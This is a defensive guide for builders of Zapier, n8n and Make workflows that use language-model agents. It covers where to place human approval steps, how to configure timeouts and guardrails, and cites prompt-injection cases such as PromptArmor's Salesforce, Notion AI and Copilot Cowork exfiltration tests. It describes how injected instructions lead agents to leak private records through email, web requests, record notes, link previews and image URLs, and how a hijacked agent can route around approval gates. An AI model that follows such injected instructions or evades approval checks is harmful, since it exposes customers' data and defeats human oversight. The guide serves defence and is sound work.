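An attacker who is also a customer could exploit the record note, because the model could copy other people's details into the attacker's own record. Another flow may then send those details out. For example, if a weekly flow emails customers their latest notes, an approval step on the agent's email tool won't stop that email.

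Two tools that share a connection can create a route around an approval step that the workflow diagram may not show. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which covers approval steps in workflows with a language model, gives the example of an agent that writes software changes and needs a person's approval before merging them. If the agent can use the merging credential itself, it can call the service directly and bypass the approval, so only the component that checks for approval must have access to that credential. In example A, pausing the email tool achieves little if the web-request tool has the same Gmail connection attached.

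### Testing each position for the pause

The table shows which routes each approval position cuts. A route is cut if a person sees the action before it happens. The table assumes that each reply uses each tool once and that the flow pauses only for the 80 emails a day that get a reply, except where the pause comes before the agent.

| Position of the pause | Email | Web request | Record note | Approvals a day |
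|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent step | Open | Open | Open | 400 |
| After the agent step | Open | Open | Open | 80 |
| Before a separate send step | Cut | Open | Open | 80 |
| On the agent's email tool | Cut | Open | Open | 80 |
| On all three tools | Cut | Cut | Cut | 240 |

An approval step before the agent step runs before the flow has fetched any private data, so it isn't on any of the three routes. The colleague who approves an email is judging only whether its text looks safe, and may not see all the text the model will read. Once they approve it, the agent can do whatever its tools allow.

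Dongol models a similar mistake, in which a user approves a reply but the approval lets through the next send call, whatever it contains. An injected instruction triggers a send call first, which leaks private data and uses up the approval, so the real reply is never sent. If the approval covers the exact message, the injected call can send only what the user approved. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, but that is a much smaller leak. Dongol's proofs cover agents with a fixed plan, but the mistake is just as easy to make with an ordinary agent step.

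An approval step placed after the agent step comes too late because the tools have already run. The reviewer may see a harmless final answer after the agent has sent data to someone else's server. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured agents' network traffic and found that data could leave through tool calls that checking the output doesn't reveal.

An approval step placed after a model step works well if the model has no tools, because the model can't have sent anything yet. On Zapier, it is easy to miss when this changes. If someone adds a web tool to an AI by Zapier step that had none, the approval step stays in the same place on the canvas, but the model can now send data through the web tool before the approval step runs.

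To pause before a separate send step, the builder removes the agent's email tool and maps the agent's draft into an ordinary email step. The agent can then no longer send email itself, but it has already made its web requests and written its notes by the time the workflow pauses. The email step must send exactly what the reviewer saw. If a model step translates or polishes the reply after the pause, nobody has approved the final text.

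Pausing the agent's email tool for approval blocks the same route and leaves the same two open. Blocking every route in the drawing requires pausing all three tools, which means up to 240 approval decisions a day. The database lookups don't need a pause, since they send nothing outside the company.

The sales flow that PromptArmor attacked shows how much the position of an approval step affects what a reviewer sees. A pause after step 1 would have shown a form response with some odd text in it. A pause before step 3 would have shown that text beside a week of Salesforce records, which step 3 was supposed to receive. Only a pause on the Gmail tool would have shown the records about to go to a stranger's address. PromptArmor ran the test without an approval step, so it's unknown whether a salesperson would have declined.

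### Tools that only read

A step that only reads a web page can still leak private data because, as described earlier, the address it requests can carry that data out. Guidance on approval often exempts read-only tools. n8n's *Production AI Playbook* says that web searches and data lookups "can run freely" while contract sends, payments and deletions wait for a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets read-only operations proceed without review as a baseline. That exemption is reasonable for a lookup in the company's own database, but a builder should put requests to arbitrary websites under the stricter approval that AWS asks for on external communications, even if the tool's name is "Read page".

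OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can automatically load a web address if it exactly matches one in a separate index of public addresses, which has no access to users' conversations. If there is no match, ChatGPT looks for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site may redirect to another one, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, when a request would pass on information from the conversation, ChatGPT either blocks it or shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, which amounts to an approval step on a reading tool.

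Anthropic instead restricts the addresses, and its *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude can open only those that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. Anthropic still warns against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. Willison (2026) had been impressed by this design but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. The restriction may also protect less in an email flow, because the builder usually maps the stranger's email into the user prompt, so links in the email could count as supplied by the user.

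Example A needs no approval step or elaborate restriction, because the builder can type the courier's web address into the web-request tool and fill in the tracking number from the order record. The request then goes to the courier, which already has the number.

### The approval message as a way out

An approval request is also an outgoing message. It may contain a customer's details, because the reviewer needs to see what the agent is about to send. If it goes to a chat channel, everyone in the channel can read it, including people with no access to the customer database. It may also contain text that a stranger wrote or influenced, and that text can include claims meant to reassure the reviewer.

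When a chat application fetches a link preview for an approval request, it can leak private data that the agent put in the link before anyone has approved or rejected the request. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through chat applications, was exposed to this leak by default on Telegram until the user turned previews off. Willison (2024) notes that applications posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. Builders should turn previews off for approval requests and send emailed requests as plain text.

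Notion's AI assistant had a similar flaw, which Notion fixed in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a test in which hidden instructions in a CV made the assistant add an image to a hiring tracker, with the tracker's contents in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit and the user's browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked whatever the user answered. A flow that writes to a shared page or record therefore needs its approval step before the write.

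Messages to the company's own staff need the same care, as the Copilot Cowork leak described earlier showed. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the attack worked in all five trials. The injected text was in a skill file, a set of instructions the user had installed, which a model is likely to follow more readily than an incoming email.

Sending the reviewer only a link and keeping the content behind a login is safest, and is close to what AWS recommends. Zapier includes a link in its notifications and requires the reviewer to log in to see the request. Zapier can also notify people by starting a second Zap, and the builder can pass extra data to it, so somebody has to trace that Zap as part of the route. n8n's approval message for a tool call can include the inputs the model wrote, which helps the reviewer but puts model-written text straight into the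 chat.

### Pausing the whole flow or a single tool call

Zapier's Request Approval action pauses the whole run until the reviewer answers. The builder can let the reviewer edit the content before answering. The pause sits between two steps, so it can't interrupt an agent step halfway through.

n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes a pause inside the agent step. The builder adds a human review step and connects one or more of the agent's tools to it. When the model calls one of those tools, the run pauses and the reviewer receives the tool's name and the inputs the model has chosen. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs with those inputs. If the reviewer declines, n8n cancels the call and informs the model.

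Pausing a single tool takes less of people's time than pausing the whole flow when the agent makes many harmless calls. But a tool added later runs without approval unless whoever adds it also connects it to the review step. Declining a call also doesn't end the run, so a hijacked model can retry the call with different inputs or try a tool that needs no approval. With a whole-flow pause, the builder can end the run when the reviewer declines.

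An approval request is harder to judge when the tool calls another workflow, because the reviewer approves the inputs but may not know what that workflow does with them. n8n also lets the builder attach its chat as a tool so that the agent can ask a person for clarification, but this isn't an approval step because the model can continue without using it.

For example A, the better choice is to send the email in a separate step outside the agent and pause for approval before that step. The agent then has no email tool, and each run can send at most one message. Pausing a single tool call suits an agent that needs the call's result before it can continue, such as one that books an appointment and then writes to confirm the time.

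### How often reviewers approve the wrong request

Even a well-placed approval step depends on a person noticing the problem, and the request may not show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file breaks the rule.

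The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or decline 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
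| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen may be no better than the log, because the range of plausible values includes no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the two screens, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests on each.

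These rates won't transfer directly to a support inbox. The volunteers probably did worse than staff would because they didn't know the business. But half of their requests were harmful, so they had reason to stay alert, whereas a colleague might approve thousands of genuine replies between attacks. At the last screen's median time, reviewing 80 replies a day would take 44 minutes.

The study favours placing the pause where the reviewer can see both the private data and its destination. In example A, a pause on the email tool shows the reviewer the recipient and the full text. If the agent first saves the data to a file and then emails a link to it, the reviewer sees only the link, so the builder should remove the file tool or give it its own pause.

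### Approval steps in public n8n templates

Few published flows have any approval step between the model and an outside action. Tang and colleagues checked this in the design files of their 6,003 n8n templates. Their program marked the steps that used a model, those that acted on an outside service, and those that applied workflow logic or asked for a person's approval. From each model step, it followed the connections forward for up to six steps to see whether the model's output could reach an outside action, and what lay in between.

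| What lay between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person's approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Excluding the last two groups, 4,268 templates had a path to an outside action, and the program detected an approval step in 3.9% of them. The researchers checked 200 templates by hand and found that the program had identified the paths correctly.

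The 2.78% includes every template with human approval on at least one path, even if another path has none, so it doesn't measure how many templates satisfy the placement rule. It would include a template that asks before sending an email but posts the model's output to a web address without asking. The 41.80% is no more reassuring, because "workflow logic" includes steps that only check the answer's format.

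The program may also have missed some human control, such as an ordinary chat step that waits for a reply, because it looked for dedicated approval steps or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval" and ignored general words such as "review". It probably counted saving a Gmail draft as an outside action, although Tang and colleagues point out that a draft leaves a person in control. It also missed paths longer than its six-step limit.

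How the search handled agent tools matters more for security. Tang and colleagues distinguish between connections that carry a run from one step to the next and connections that attach a tool or model to an agent. They say the search followed execution paths, and don't mention following attached tools. An agent that emails people through an attached tool, with no later step, could therefore be among the 1,363 templates in which the search found no path. The search could also have missed an approval step on that tool. Agent tools are common. Another part of the study counted 3,435 connections between agents and tools.

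Design files can't show how flows run, and companies may add or remove approval steps when they adopt a template. Still, builders of other automations also seldom add protection themselves. Among 881 GitHub workflows in which outside text could reach an agent, Wang and colleagues found that 56 (6.4%) had an effective guard written into the workflow. Another 335 (38.0%) were protected by a guard built into a ready-made component. Guards aren't always approval steps, so the GitHub and n8n percentages aren't comparable, but the GitHub result suggests that protection reaches far more flows when it comes with the component.

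### When redesign makes approval unnecessary

An approval step is a weak substitute for a redesign that removes the attacker's route. Suppose a reviewer approves one in four of an attacker's requests, roughly the best result in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and each decision is independent. The attacker then needs about four emails on average to get one approval. With the original agent in example A, that approval can expose 500 records. If the flow looks up only the sender's own record, the same mistake exposes only what the sender could have asked for anyway.

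A builder can leave out the approval step if the worst a model could do by obeying every instruction it read is acceptable. In the rebuilt example A, the prepared replies about order status, invoices and returns meet this condition, and they go to the address in the customer's record. The 30 free-text replies still become drafts, but the colleague who sends them mainly checks for wrong promises and rude or misleading text.

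Human approval is worth the time when the right decision depends on something the flow can't determine. If a customer asks for invoices to go to a new address, only someone who contacts the customer using details already on file can tell whether the request is genuine. Refunds, changes to bank details and permanent deletions also warrant approval, as do replies that must send private information to a recipient nobody could specify in advance.

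The model shouldn't decide which cases a person sees. n8n suggests sending a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This can catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker's text can also influence the confidence score. AWS makes the same point about risk ratings and recommends treating fixed rules as the authority. In an invoice template that Tang and colleagues examine, ordinary code compares each invoice with existing records and sends unclear cases to a reviewer on Slack. The model doesn't make that decision, but a forged invoice with tidy details may not look unclear. A rule requiring approval for every new supplier would catch it if it named a new supplier.

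n8n also treats a 99% approval rate as a strong sign that a flow can do without the approval step, apart from occasional checks. That rate shows that the model's drafts are usually good, but says very little about attacks. If one malicious request a month arrives among 2,400 genuine replies, the approval rate will be above 99% whether the reviewer catches it or not.

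## Configuring approval on Zapier, n8n and Make

Even a correctly placed approval step can let a bad message out if nobody answers the request or if the flow sends something other than what the reviewer read. An approval step fails closed if the flow stops after a refusal or no answer, and fails open if the flow continues. Zapier and n8n allow both, and a builder can pick the wrong one without noticing because they behave the same when reviewers approve promptly.

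Most examples below use the support inbox from example A, which has 80 replies a day and a pause before a separate send step.

### Zapier's Request Approval action

Zapier's approval step is the Request Approval action in its built-in Human in the Loop app. Separate menus control what happens after a refusal and what happens when nobody answers in time.

| Setting | Value that fails closed | Value that fails open |
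|---|---|---|
| Action if reviewer declines | Stop run | Continue run |
| On timeout | End run | Skip and continue |

The builder should open both menus in every approval step instead of trusting whatever is already selected.

The open values are useful when a manager needs to know that a customer is still waiting, because "End run" stops everything after the pause, including any step that would send that alert. The builder can instead choose "Skip and continue" and add a branch that sends the reply only if the approval step's Decision field is exactly `approved`, and otherwise messages the manager. But the branch is then the only protection. If a colleague deletes it or adds a send step outside it, a reply can go out even if nobody responds to the approval request. For replies to customers, "End run" with a reminder is safer. Zapier can send the reminder after any delay the builder sets.

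Zapier's run history can hide a mistake because it gives the status "Success" both to approved steps and to declined or expired requests where the builder let the run continue. To find out whether anyone approved a message, a colleague has to open the step and read its Decision field. Requests that stopped the run appear as "Filtered". Someone should review those every day, since each may mean a customer never got an answer.

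Zapier doesn't automatically retry a run that stopped this way. Someone can replay the whole run, but the reviewer then has to decide again, which is right because the replay may produce a different draft.

Zapier's "Test step" button doesn't test the approval step, because it only creates sample values and sends nothing to the reviewer. *Human in the loop approval not working as expected* (AbnerC, 2026) describes a Zap with separate paths for approved and declined requests, in which a declined request seemed to go down the approved path during testing. A Zapier consultant replied that the step completes normally after either answer and returns the decision as data, so each path needs its own condition. AbnerC already had such a condition, and the consultant then suggested that leftover test data was to blame and recommended a live run. Zapier's support team later found that the run had ended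 as a rejection. The fault was therefore probably in the test display, but only a live run could have settled the question.

A few limits affect how a small company can use the action:

- On the Pro plan, a builder can send requests only to themselves, so the person who built the flow also approves its output.
- Reviewers need a Zapier account, and the builder has to share the Zap with them.
- Only one person can complete a review. Adding three reviewers means that the first to answer decides for all of them. A payment that needs two signatures needs two approval steps with different reviewers.
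- The action can't go inside a loop or anywhere after one. If the builder of example B used Zapier's looping step to go through the 50 pages, an approval step couldn't follow it in the same Zap. The loop could save each result to a table, and a second Zap could request approval for each new row.

Spector (2026), in *Human in the Loop*, warns that if approval requests arrive in the inbox that triggers the Zap, each request starts another run, which sends another request, and so on. Zapier advises filtering out its own notifications, but sending them to a different mailbox is cleaner.

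### Zapier's Slack action and its agents

Zapier's Slack app also has a Request Approval action. It has the same name as the built-in action but different settings. In the Slack action, the list of approvers and the Decline button are both optional.

Without a Decline button, the reviewer can only approve or wait. Zapier keeps the request pending for up to 30 days before it expires. The Zap doesn't continue, but nobody finds out that the reviewer objected. With the button, the step returns a Status of "Approved" or "Declined", and the builder adds a filter that continues only on "Approved". Publishing a new version of the Zap cancels every run still waiting on the old one, so a builder who edits the Zap at midday may lose replies that have been awaiting approval since the morning.

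The action lets the builder enter web addresses that open in the reviewer's browser after a decision. The builder should type these by hand or leave them blank. If an address contained text that the model wrote, the reviewer's browser would send that text to the linked site. This would happen even after a refusal if the builder had filled in the address for the Decline button.

Zapier's older agents product had much weaker approval. Zapier's *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* tells builders to write a sentence in the agent's instructions asking it to get confirmation before going on. The pause then depends on the model following that sentence, which is what an injected instruction is meant to prevent. As Zapier moves these agents into ordinary Zaps, the sentence presumably moves with the rest of the prompt. A reviewer who finds such a sentence in a Zap's prompt should treat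 the flow as having no approval step.

### n8n's time limit

In n8n, the steps for Slack, Gmail, Microsoft Teams and ordinary email have a "Send and Wait for Response" operation, which sends a message with buttons and pauses the workflow until someone presses one. The "Limit Wait Time" option can cause trouble because, as described in n8n's *Send Email*, it makes the workflow resume after the limit instead of cancelling the request. According to n8n's guide to human oversight, the workflow then continues "with no approval data attached".

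Everything then depends on how the builder words the next condition. Two versions look equivalent and behave differently when nobody answers:

| What happened | "Send if `approved` is true" | "Stop if `approved` is false, otherwise send" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | Sends | Sends |
| Reviewer declined | Stops | Stops |
| Nobody answered | Stops | **Sends** |

The condition should therefore check that the message was approved, not just that it wasn't refused. A workflow with no condition is worse, because it sends the message even after a refusal.

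n8n recommends three branches, one each for approved, declined and timed out, and suggests that the last one notify a backup reviewer. If the backup gets a new approval request, its answer needs its own condition. n8n also suggests sending declined drafts back to the model for revision. In that case the revised draft has to return to a point before the pause, or the workflow will send text that nobody has approved.

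Leaving the time limit off also fails closed because the workflow keeps waiting, but forgotten requests pile up unnoticed. n8n suggests limits of two to four hours for everyday approvals and 24 hours for bigger decisions. These limits need adjusting to office hours. With a four-hour limit, a request sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday expires at 9 p.m., and requests sent over the weekend also expire before staff return.

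The builder can also show only an approve button. Reviewers can then refuse only by not responding, so the builder has to set up the timed-out branch to handle a timeout as a refusal.

n8n's guide suggests collecting approvals into a single digest when there are many. Builders should be careful with that. gotoHuman, which sells a review tool for n8n, warns that a send-and-wait step given several items resumes only once, for the first response. If the builder passes ten drafts into one such step, a single click may settle all ten or leave nine unanswered. It's simpler to request approval for one reply at a time.

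Some builders create their own approval pause with n8n's Wait step, which resumes the workflow when something opens a web link generated for that run. n8n's *Wait* explains that all the Wait steps in a run share this link by default, and each visit releases the next one. A reviewer who clicks twice could therefore approve the second request before seeing it. Adding a different suffix to each step's link prevents this. The workflow also resumes when the Wait step's time limit expires, so the same condition has to follow the step.

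### n8n's review step for agent tools

If the agent itself sends the email, a human review step on its email tool blocks the message when the reviewer refuses, because n8n cancels the call. n8n enforces the pause whatever the agent's prompt contains. The builder still has to list the tools that need approval in the agent's system prompt, but only so that the agent handles a refusal sensibly. n8n's guide to the feature doesn't explain what happens if nobody responds, so the builder should test this by leaving a request unanswered.

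In n8n, the default way to describe a tool call to the reviewer is the variable `$tool.parameters`, which inserts only the inputs that the model fills in. If the builder fixed the recipient of an email, or mapped it from the customer's record, the reviewer sees the subject and body but not where the email is going. The builder should add every field that affects the result to the approval message by hand. Another variable, `$tool.name`, inserts the step's name as it appears on the canvas, so the builder should replace a name like "Gmail2" with a descriptive one, such as "Send email to customer".

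OSV's *CVE-2026-86077* (2026) records a flaw affecting n8n's approval pauses, which was fixed in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2. Companies that host n8n themselves should run one of those versions or a newer one.

### Make's approval app and a substitute for it

Most Make customers have no ready-made approval step. The Human in the Loop app requires the Enterprise plan and is in closed beta for invited customers, according to Make's *Human in the Loop*. The app has a module that creates a review request and a trigger that fires when a review is finished. Make's *Connect Human in the loop (Enterprise) integrations* lists three outcomes for that trigger: approved, adjusted and canceled. The trigger fires on all three, so the next module needs a filter to keep out canceled requests.

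Everyone else has to build the pause from two scenarios. In *Email Approval*, a thread on Make's forum, a user called Michal describes the method. The first scenario generates the text, stores it in a database under an ID and emails the reviewer some buttons. Pressing a button starts the second scenario, which fetches the record by its ID and acts on the choice. In another thread, *Triggering scenario in the middle upon users approval*, a builder who got similar advice asked how the first scenario's output would reach the second. The stored record carries it, so the email should contain only the ID, and the second scenario should read everything else from the database.

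Adapted to example A, with a few checks that the forum version leaves out, it looks like this:

```
SCENARIO 1
new email → MODEL STEP: write reply
          → store: random ID, recipient, text, time, status "waiting"
          → tell the reviewer that a draft is ready

SCENARIO 2
reviewer's decision → fetch the record with that ID
          → FILTER: decision is "approve", status is "waiting",
                    record is less than 24 hours old?      no → stop
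          → set status to "sent"
          → send the stored text to the stored recipient
```

This design is safer in one respect than those on the other two platforms, because the scenario that sends email starts only when someone makes a decision. If nobody answers, no email goes out, and there is no timeout setting to misconfigure.

Changing the status before sending the email means that a second click does nothing, because the workflow stops when the record is no longer "waiting". If the email then fails to send, the record will still be marked "sent" and a colleague has to notice the error, but that is better than issuing two refunds. A long random ID keeps anyone from approving other people's drafts by trying the next number.

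The same thread describes a version that uses a Google Sheet instead of buttons. The first scenario adds a row, the reviewer types "true" in the "approved" column, and the second scenario watches for changes and processes approved rows. This is probably the better choice for a small team, because the reviewer has to log in to Google, can see and correct the text in the row, and leaves a record in the sheet's version history. The first scenario must never let the model fill in the "approved" column, and only reviewers should have permission to edit the sheet. The second scenario should skip rows it has already sent, because correcting a typo in an old row also counts as a change.

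### Who can press the button

An approval is only as good as the platform's knowledge of who gave it. Here the steps differ more than their similar buttons suggest.

| Approval step | Who can answer | What it records about them |
|---|---|---|
| Zapier, Human in the Loop | The chosen reviewers, logged in to Zapier | Decision in the audit log |
| Zapier, Slack action | The listed approvers, if the builder lists any | Slack name, shown in the channel |
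| n8n, link buttons | Anyone who has the link | Nothing but the decision and the time |
| n8n, approvals in Slack (preview) | The listed approvers, or anyone who can see the message if the list is empty | Name, ID, username and usually email address |
| Make, two scenarios with emailed buttons | Anyone who has the link | Whatever the builder stores |
| Make, two scenarios with a sheet | Anyone who can edit the sheet | The sheet's version history |

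In Zapier, the builder should choose "Specific members of my account" as the reviewer type. The alternative, "Anyone", is for reviewers outside the company.

n8n uses link buttons by default. n8n's *Approvals* explains that each link carries a signature, so nobody can alter it to change the decision, but n8n can't tell who clicked. If a reviewer forwards the email to ask a colleague's opinion, the colleague can approve the request. The first decision stands, and later clicks have no effect. The newer approvals inside Slack fix this, provided that the builder turns on "Capture Who Responded" and fills in "Restrict Who Can Approve". When someone else clicks, they get a private refusal and the workflow keeps waiting. The list doesn't control who can read the request, so customer details still belong in a private channel. n8n is rolling the feature out gradually and advises against relying on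 previews in production. Until it is stable, link buttons are acceptable for a reply that can do little harm. Elastic, whose automation tool sends similar links, tells users not to use them for anything hard to reverse, and an email containing someone else's data is impossible to take back.

Many companies' mail systems open the links in incoming messages to check for malware, and this can approve or decline a request without anyone choosing to. Atlassian's *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks* reports that this happened in its own product when customers had allowed approval without signing in. Since a change in March 2025, recorded in GitHub's *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit* (2025), n8n has ignored visits to approval links by software that identifies itself as a bot, but some scanners may not identify themselves. n8n's Wait step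 has a similar "Ignore Bots" option, which the builder has to turn on, and the step can also require a password.

ByteChef, another automation platform, handles this more reliably. According to its *Human-in-the-Loop (Approval)*, a link in an email only opens a page with the decision already selected, and the decision doesn't count until the person clicks "Confirm". Builders who make their own buttons in Make should copy this, or avoid the problem by using the sheet.

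The approval request also shouldn't go to any mailbox or channel that the flow's agent can read, because an agent that can search the support inbox and open links might answer its own request.

### Sending what the reviewer approved

After an approval in Zapier, the builder can fill the email body from three places: the model step's original answer, the "Submitted Content" fields that Zapier sent for review, and the "Edited Content" fields that appear if the reviewer changed something. Picking the wrong one discards the reviewer's edits. For example, a reviewer might delete another customer's phone number from the model's draft and click Approve. If the send step still takes its text from the model step, the recipient gets the phone number, even though the run history shows an approval and the reviewer remembers removing it.

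Mapping the edited field instead could send the customer a blank email. Zapier creates that field when the reviewer edits the content, so it may be missing or empty if the reviewer approves the draft unchanged.

The simplest solution is to set "Let Reviewer edit content?" to "No" and send the submitted field. A reviewer who wants changes declines the request and writes the reply by hand. If reviewers often correct drafts, the builder can allow editing and add two paths after the approval, one for runs where the edited field has a value and one for runs where it doesn't. Zapier then lets the reviewer change any field in the request, including the recipient. The send step should still take the recipient from the submitted field so that an accidental edit can't redirect the email.

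In n8n, the approval step returns a yes or no and the time, but not the reviewed text, so the builder has to map the send step to the same earlier field that the approval message shows. If the message shows the model's draft but the send step uses a version that a later step has reformatted, the text sent can differ from the text approved. Any step that cleans up the text, including one that strips invisible characters, should run before the approval request goes out. n8n's "Free Text" and "Custom Form" response types let the reviewer type a replacement, which the send step then has to use.

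If the flow looks up the recipient's address again after approval, and the customer record changed during the wait, the email goes to an address the reviewer never saw. The flow should look up the address once, show it to the reviewer and send the email to that same address.

### What the request should show

An approval request can mislead its reviewer, because the model may have written part of it after reading a stranger's text. The parts that matter most should therefore come from the fields the send step will use, with no summary by a model in between. For a reply in example A, the reviewer needs to see:

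- the full address of every recipient, including CC, BCC and reply-to, without display names;
- the complete text of the reply;
- the name of each attachment, and where the flow got it;
- every link written out as a plain web address, so that the reviewer can see where it leads and not just the words that a customer would click on;
- the customer's original email, clearly marked as coming from outside.

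n8n recommends including the original email because a reviewer who sees both can decide faster and better. It also exposes a common sign of trouble, a reply that answers something the customer didn't ask. But the original is the one part of the request that an attacker controls completely, so it should come last, after the recipient and the reply.

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when the screen also showed the exact inputs, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps. For an email, the inputs are the address and the text, and the rule might be one line such as "Replies may contain only the details of the customer who wrote in." The builder types that line into the request message to remind the reviewer what to look for.

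AWS warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action or making them read through raw logs, and suggests highlighting the facts that the decision depends on. In Zapier, the builder can put the recipient and the rule in the request message and the longer texts in the content fields.

Button labels can help a little. "Send to customer" reminds the reviewer what a click does, whereas a reviewer could take "Approve" to mean that the text reads well. Zapier allows 75 characters but may cut off a long label.

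### The reviewer's time and attention

Suppose a careful decision takes 45 seconds, slightly longer than the volunteers typically took on the two most detailed screens. Most replies need no more than that if the reviewer checks them without rewriting them.

| What needs approval | Requests a day | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply in the original example A | 80 | 60 minutes |
| Only the free-text replies in the rebuilt version | 30 | 22.5 minutes |
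| Only the 10 riskiest replies | 10 | 7.5 minutes |

Some companies can spare an hour a day for approvals, but nearly all of that hour would go to clicking "Approve" on good drafts. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, though it gives no figures, and the volunteers' short test doesn't measure this habit either. If a person reviewed only the 10 riskiest requests a day and one malicious request a month was among them, it would be one in 300 instead of one in 2,400. Constant vigilance is still too much to expect at that rate, but it is reasonable to ask a colleague for 7.5 minutes of attention a day.

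Reviewing only 10 replies means that the other 70 go out unread. So the rules that pick the 10 have to be ones that ordinary filters can check, and the 70 have to be harmless even if the model misbehaves. For example, a filter could send a reply to a person if it:

- has an attachment;
- contains a web address outside the company's own site;
- mentions a refund or bank details;
- is longer than 2,000 characters.

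The last rule limits bulk theft. At 200 characters a record, a reply that passes it can hold at most 10 customer records, compared with the 500 that one email could expose in the original flow. The rule doesn't protect a customer whose record is the only one the attacker wants, so the lookup has to be limited to the sender's own record before anyone cuts the number of approvals.

If a flow emails the same supplier every week, asking a person to approve each message teaches them to approve without reading. AWS allows a reviewer to approve such a pattern once, as long as the approval covers one specific case, someone can revoke it, and riskier actions either don't qualify or need periodic reapproval. On these platforms, that means adding the supplier's exact address to an allowlist. Approving "all emails to suppliers" would let messages to any supplier go out without review.

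Approval should go to someone who can recognise a wrong answer. A support lead knows that the company never asks for card numbers by email, but an intern may not. Splitting the 80 replies among four people cuts each person's share to 15 minutes, but then nobody sees all the day's requests, so a run of similar odd emails is easier to miss.

A company can measure how often its reviewers approve bad requests by having a colleague submit one test request a day that breaks the rule, such as a reply containing an invented customer's details. The test uses a recipient address that the company owns, so a wrong approval does no harm. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. If they approve five of 20 tests, they miss about a quarter of the obvious cases, and the real ones will be less obvious. A perfect score on 20 tests would not rule out frequent misses, because a reviewer who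 misses one bad request in seven would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

The timestamps are useful too. If someone approved 15 requests within a minute, they can't have read them.

### Four checks before the flow goes live

The builder should run these checks on the published flow with real approval requests, because Zapier's editor test uses sample data. The checks need only a test message that starts the flow and a company-owned recipient mailbox. A made-up word in the draft makes it easy to tell which version arrived.

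1. **Approve.** One email arrives, at the address the request showed, with exactly the text the reviewer saw. On n8n and Make, the reviewer then clicks the button again, and no second email should arrive. If requests come by email, the builder should also send one and leave it alone for a few minutes, in case a link scanner answers it.
2. **Decline.** No email arrives, and no other step after the pause writes anything. If the pause is on an agent's tool in n8n, the builder also reads the rest of the run to see whether the agent tried again or used a different tool.
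3. **No answer.** The builder sets the time limit to one minute, ignores the request and confirms that nothing goes out. This is the check that people skip and the one most likely to find a mistake. Afterwards, the builder restores the normal limit and makes sure that somebody hears about expired requests.
4. **Edited content.** The reviewer deletes the made-up word and approves. The email should arrive without it. The reviewer then approves a second draft without changing anything, to make sure that it doesn't arrive blank. If the step doesn't allow editing, the builder checks that there is no way to change the text between the request and the send step.

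Anyone who changes a step after the pause, or moves the flow to a new approval channel, should run all four again.

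## Screening incoming text and testing the finished flow

The redesign limits what a hijacked model can do, and the approval step has a person review the riskiest messages. A builder can also try to catch an injected instruction before the model reads it. Zapier and n8n both offer a guardrail step that scans text and returns a result the flow can branch on. Adding one takes a few minutes. Its value depends on how many attacks it misses and how many legitimate customer messages it flags, and the published figures for both vary widely.

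### What guardrail steps scan and return

*AI Guardrails* (Spector, 2026) describes four checks in Zapier's built-in app, for prompt injection, personal data, toxic language and sentiment. The injection check sends the text to a language model on Amazon's servers and returns a detection status and a recommended action. The personal-data check uses a simpler classifier that detects more than 30 types of data, such as names and card numbers. It returns pass or fail and the types it found, and works only in English and Spanish.

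If the "Throw Error if…" setting is "True", the Zap stops when the check finds something, so a customer whose email triggers the check by mistake never gets an answer. If it is "False", the Zap continues and leaves the result in the step's output, and detected attacks get through unless a later filter or path acts on that result. For a support inbox, the best arrangement is probably "False" followed by two paths. One continues only if the status is exactly the value that means "nothing found", and the other sends everything else, including an empty result, to a colleague.

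n8n's *Guardrails* describes two operations for the builder to choose between. "Check Text for Violations" sends any text that fails a check to a separate Fail branch. "Sanitize Text" replaces web addresses, secret keys and personal data with placeholders and lets the text through. The check closest to injection detection is called "Jailbreak". It needs a connected chat model, so its accuracy depends on that model.

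The Jailbreak check also has a threshold between 0 and 1. n8n defines it as the confidence the model needs to flag a text, but also says that "a higher threshold is stricter". Requiring more confidence should mean flagging fewer emails, so a builder who raises the threshold to tighten security may loosen it instead. Testing the same suspicious message at 0.3 and 0.9 should show which way it works.

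Make appears to have no built-in equivalent. A builder can add a module that asks a model to answer either "clean" or "suspicious", then a filter that continues only if the answer is exactly "clean".

All these injection checks send the incoming text to another model, which an attacker may also fool. But that model has no tools and returns only a verdict, so the worst result is that it approves malicious text.

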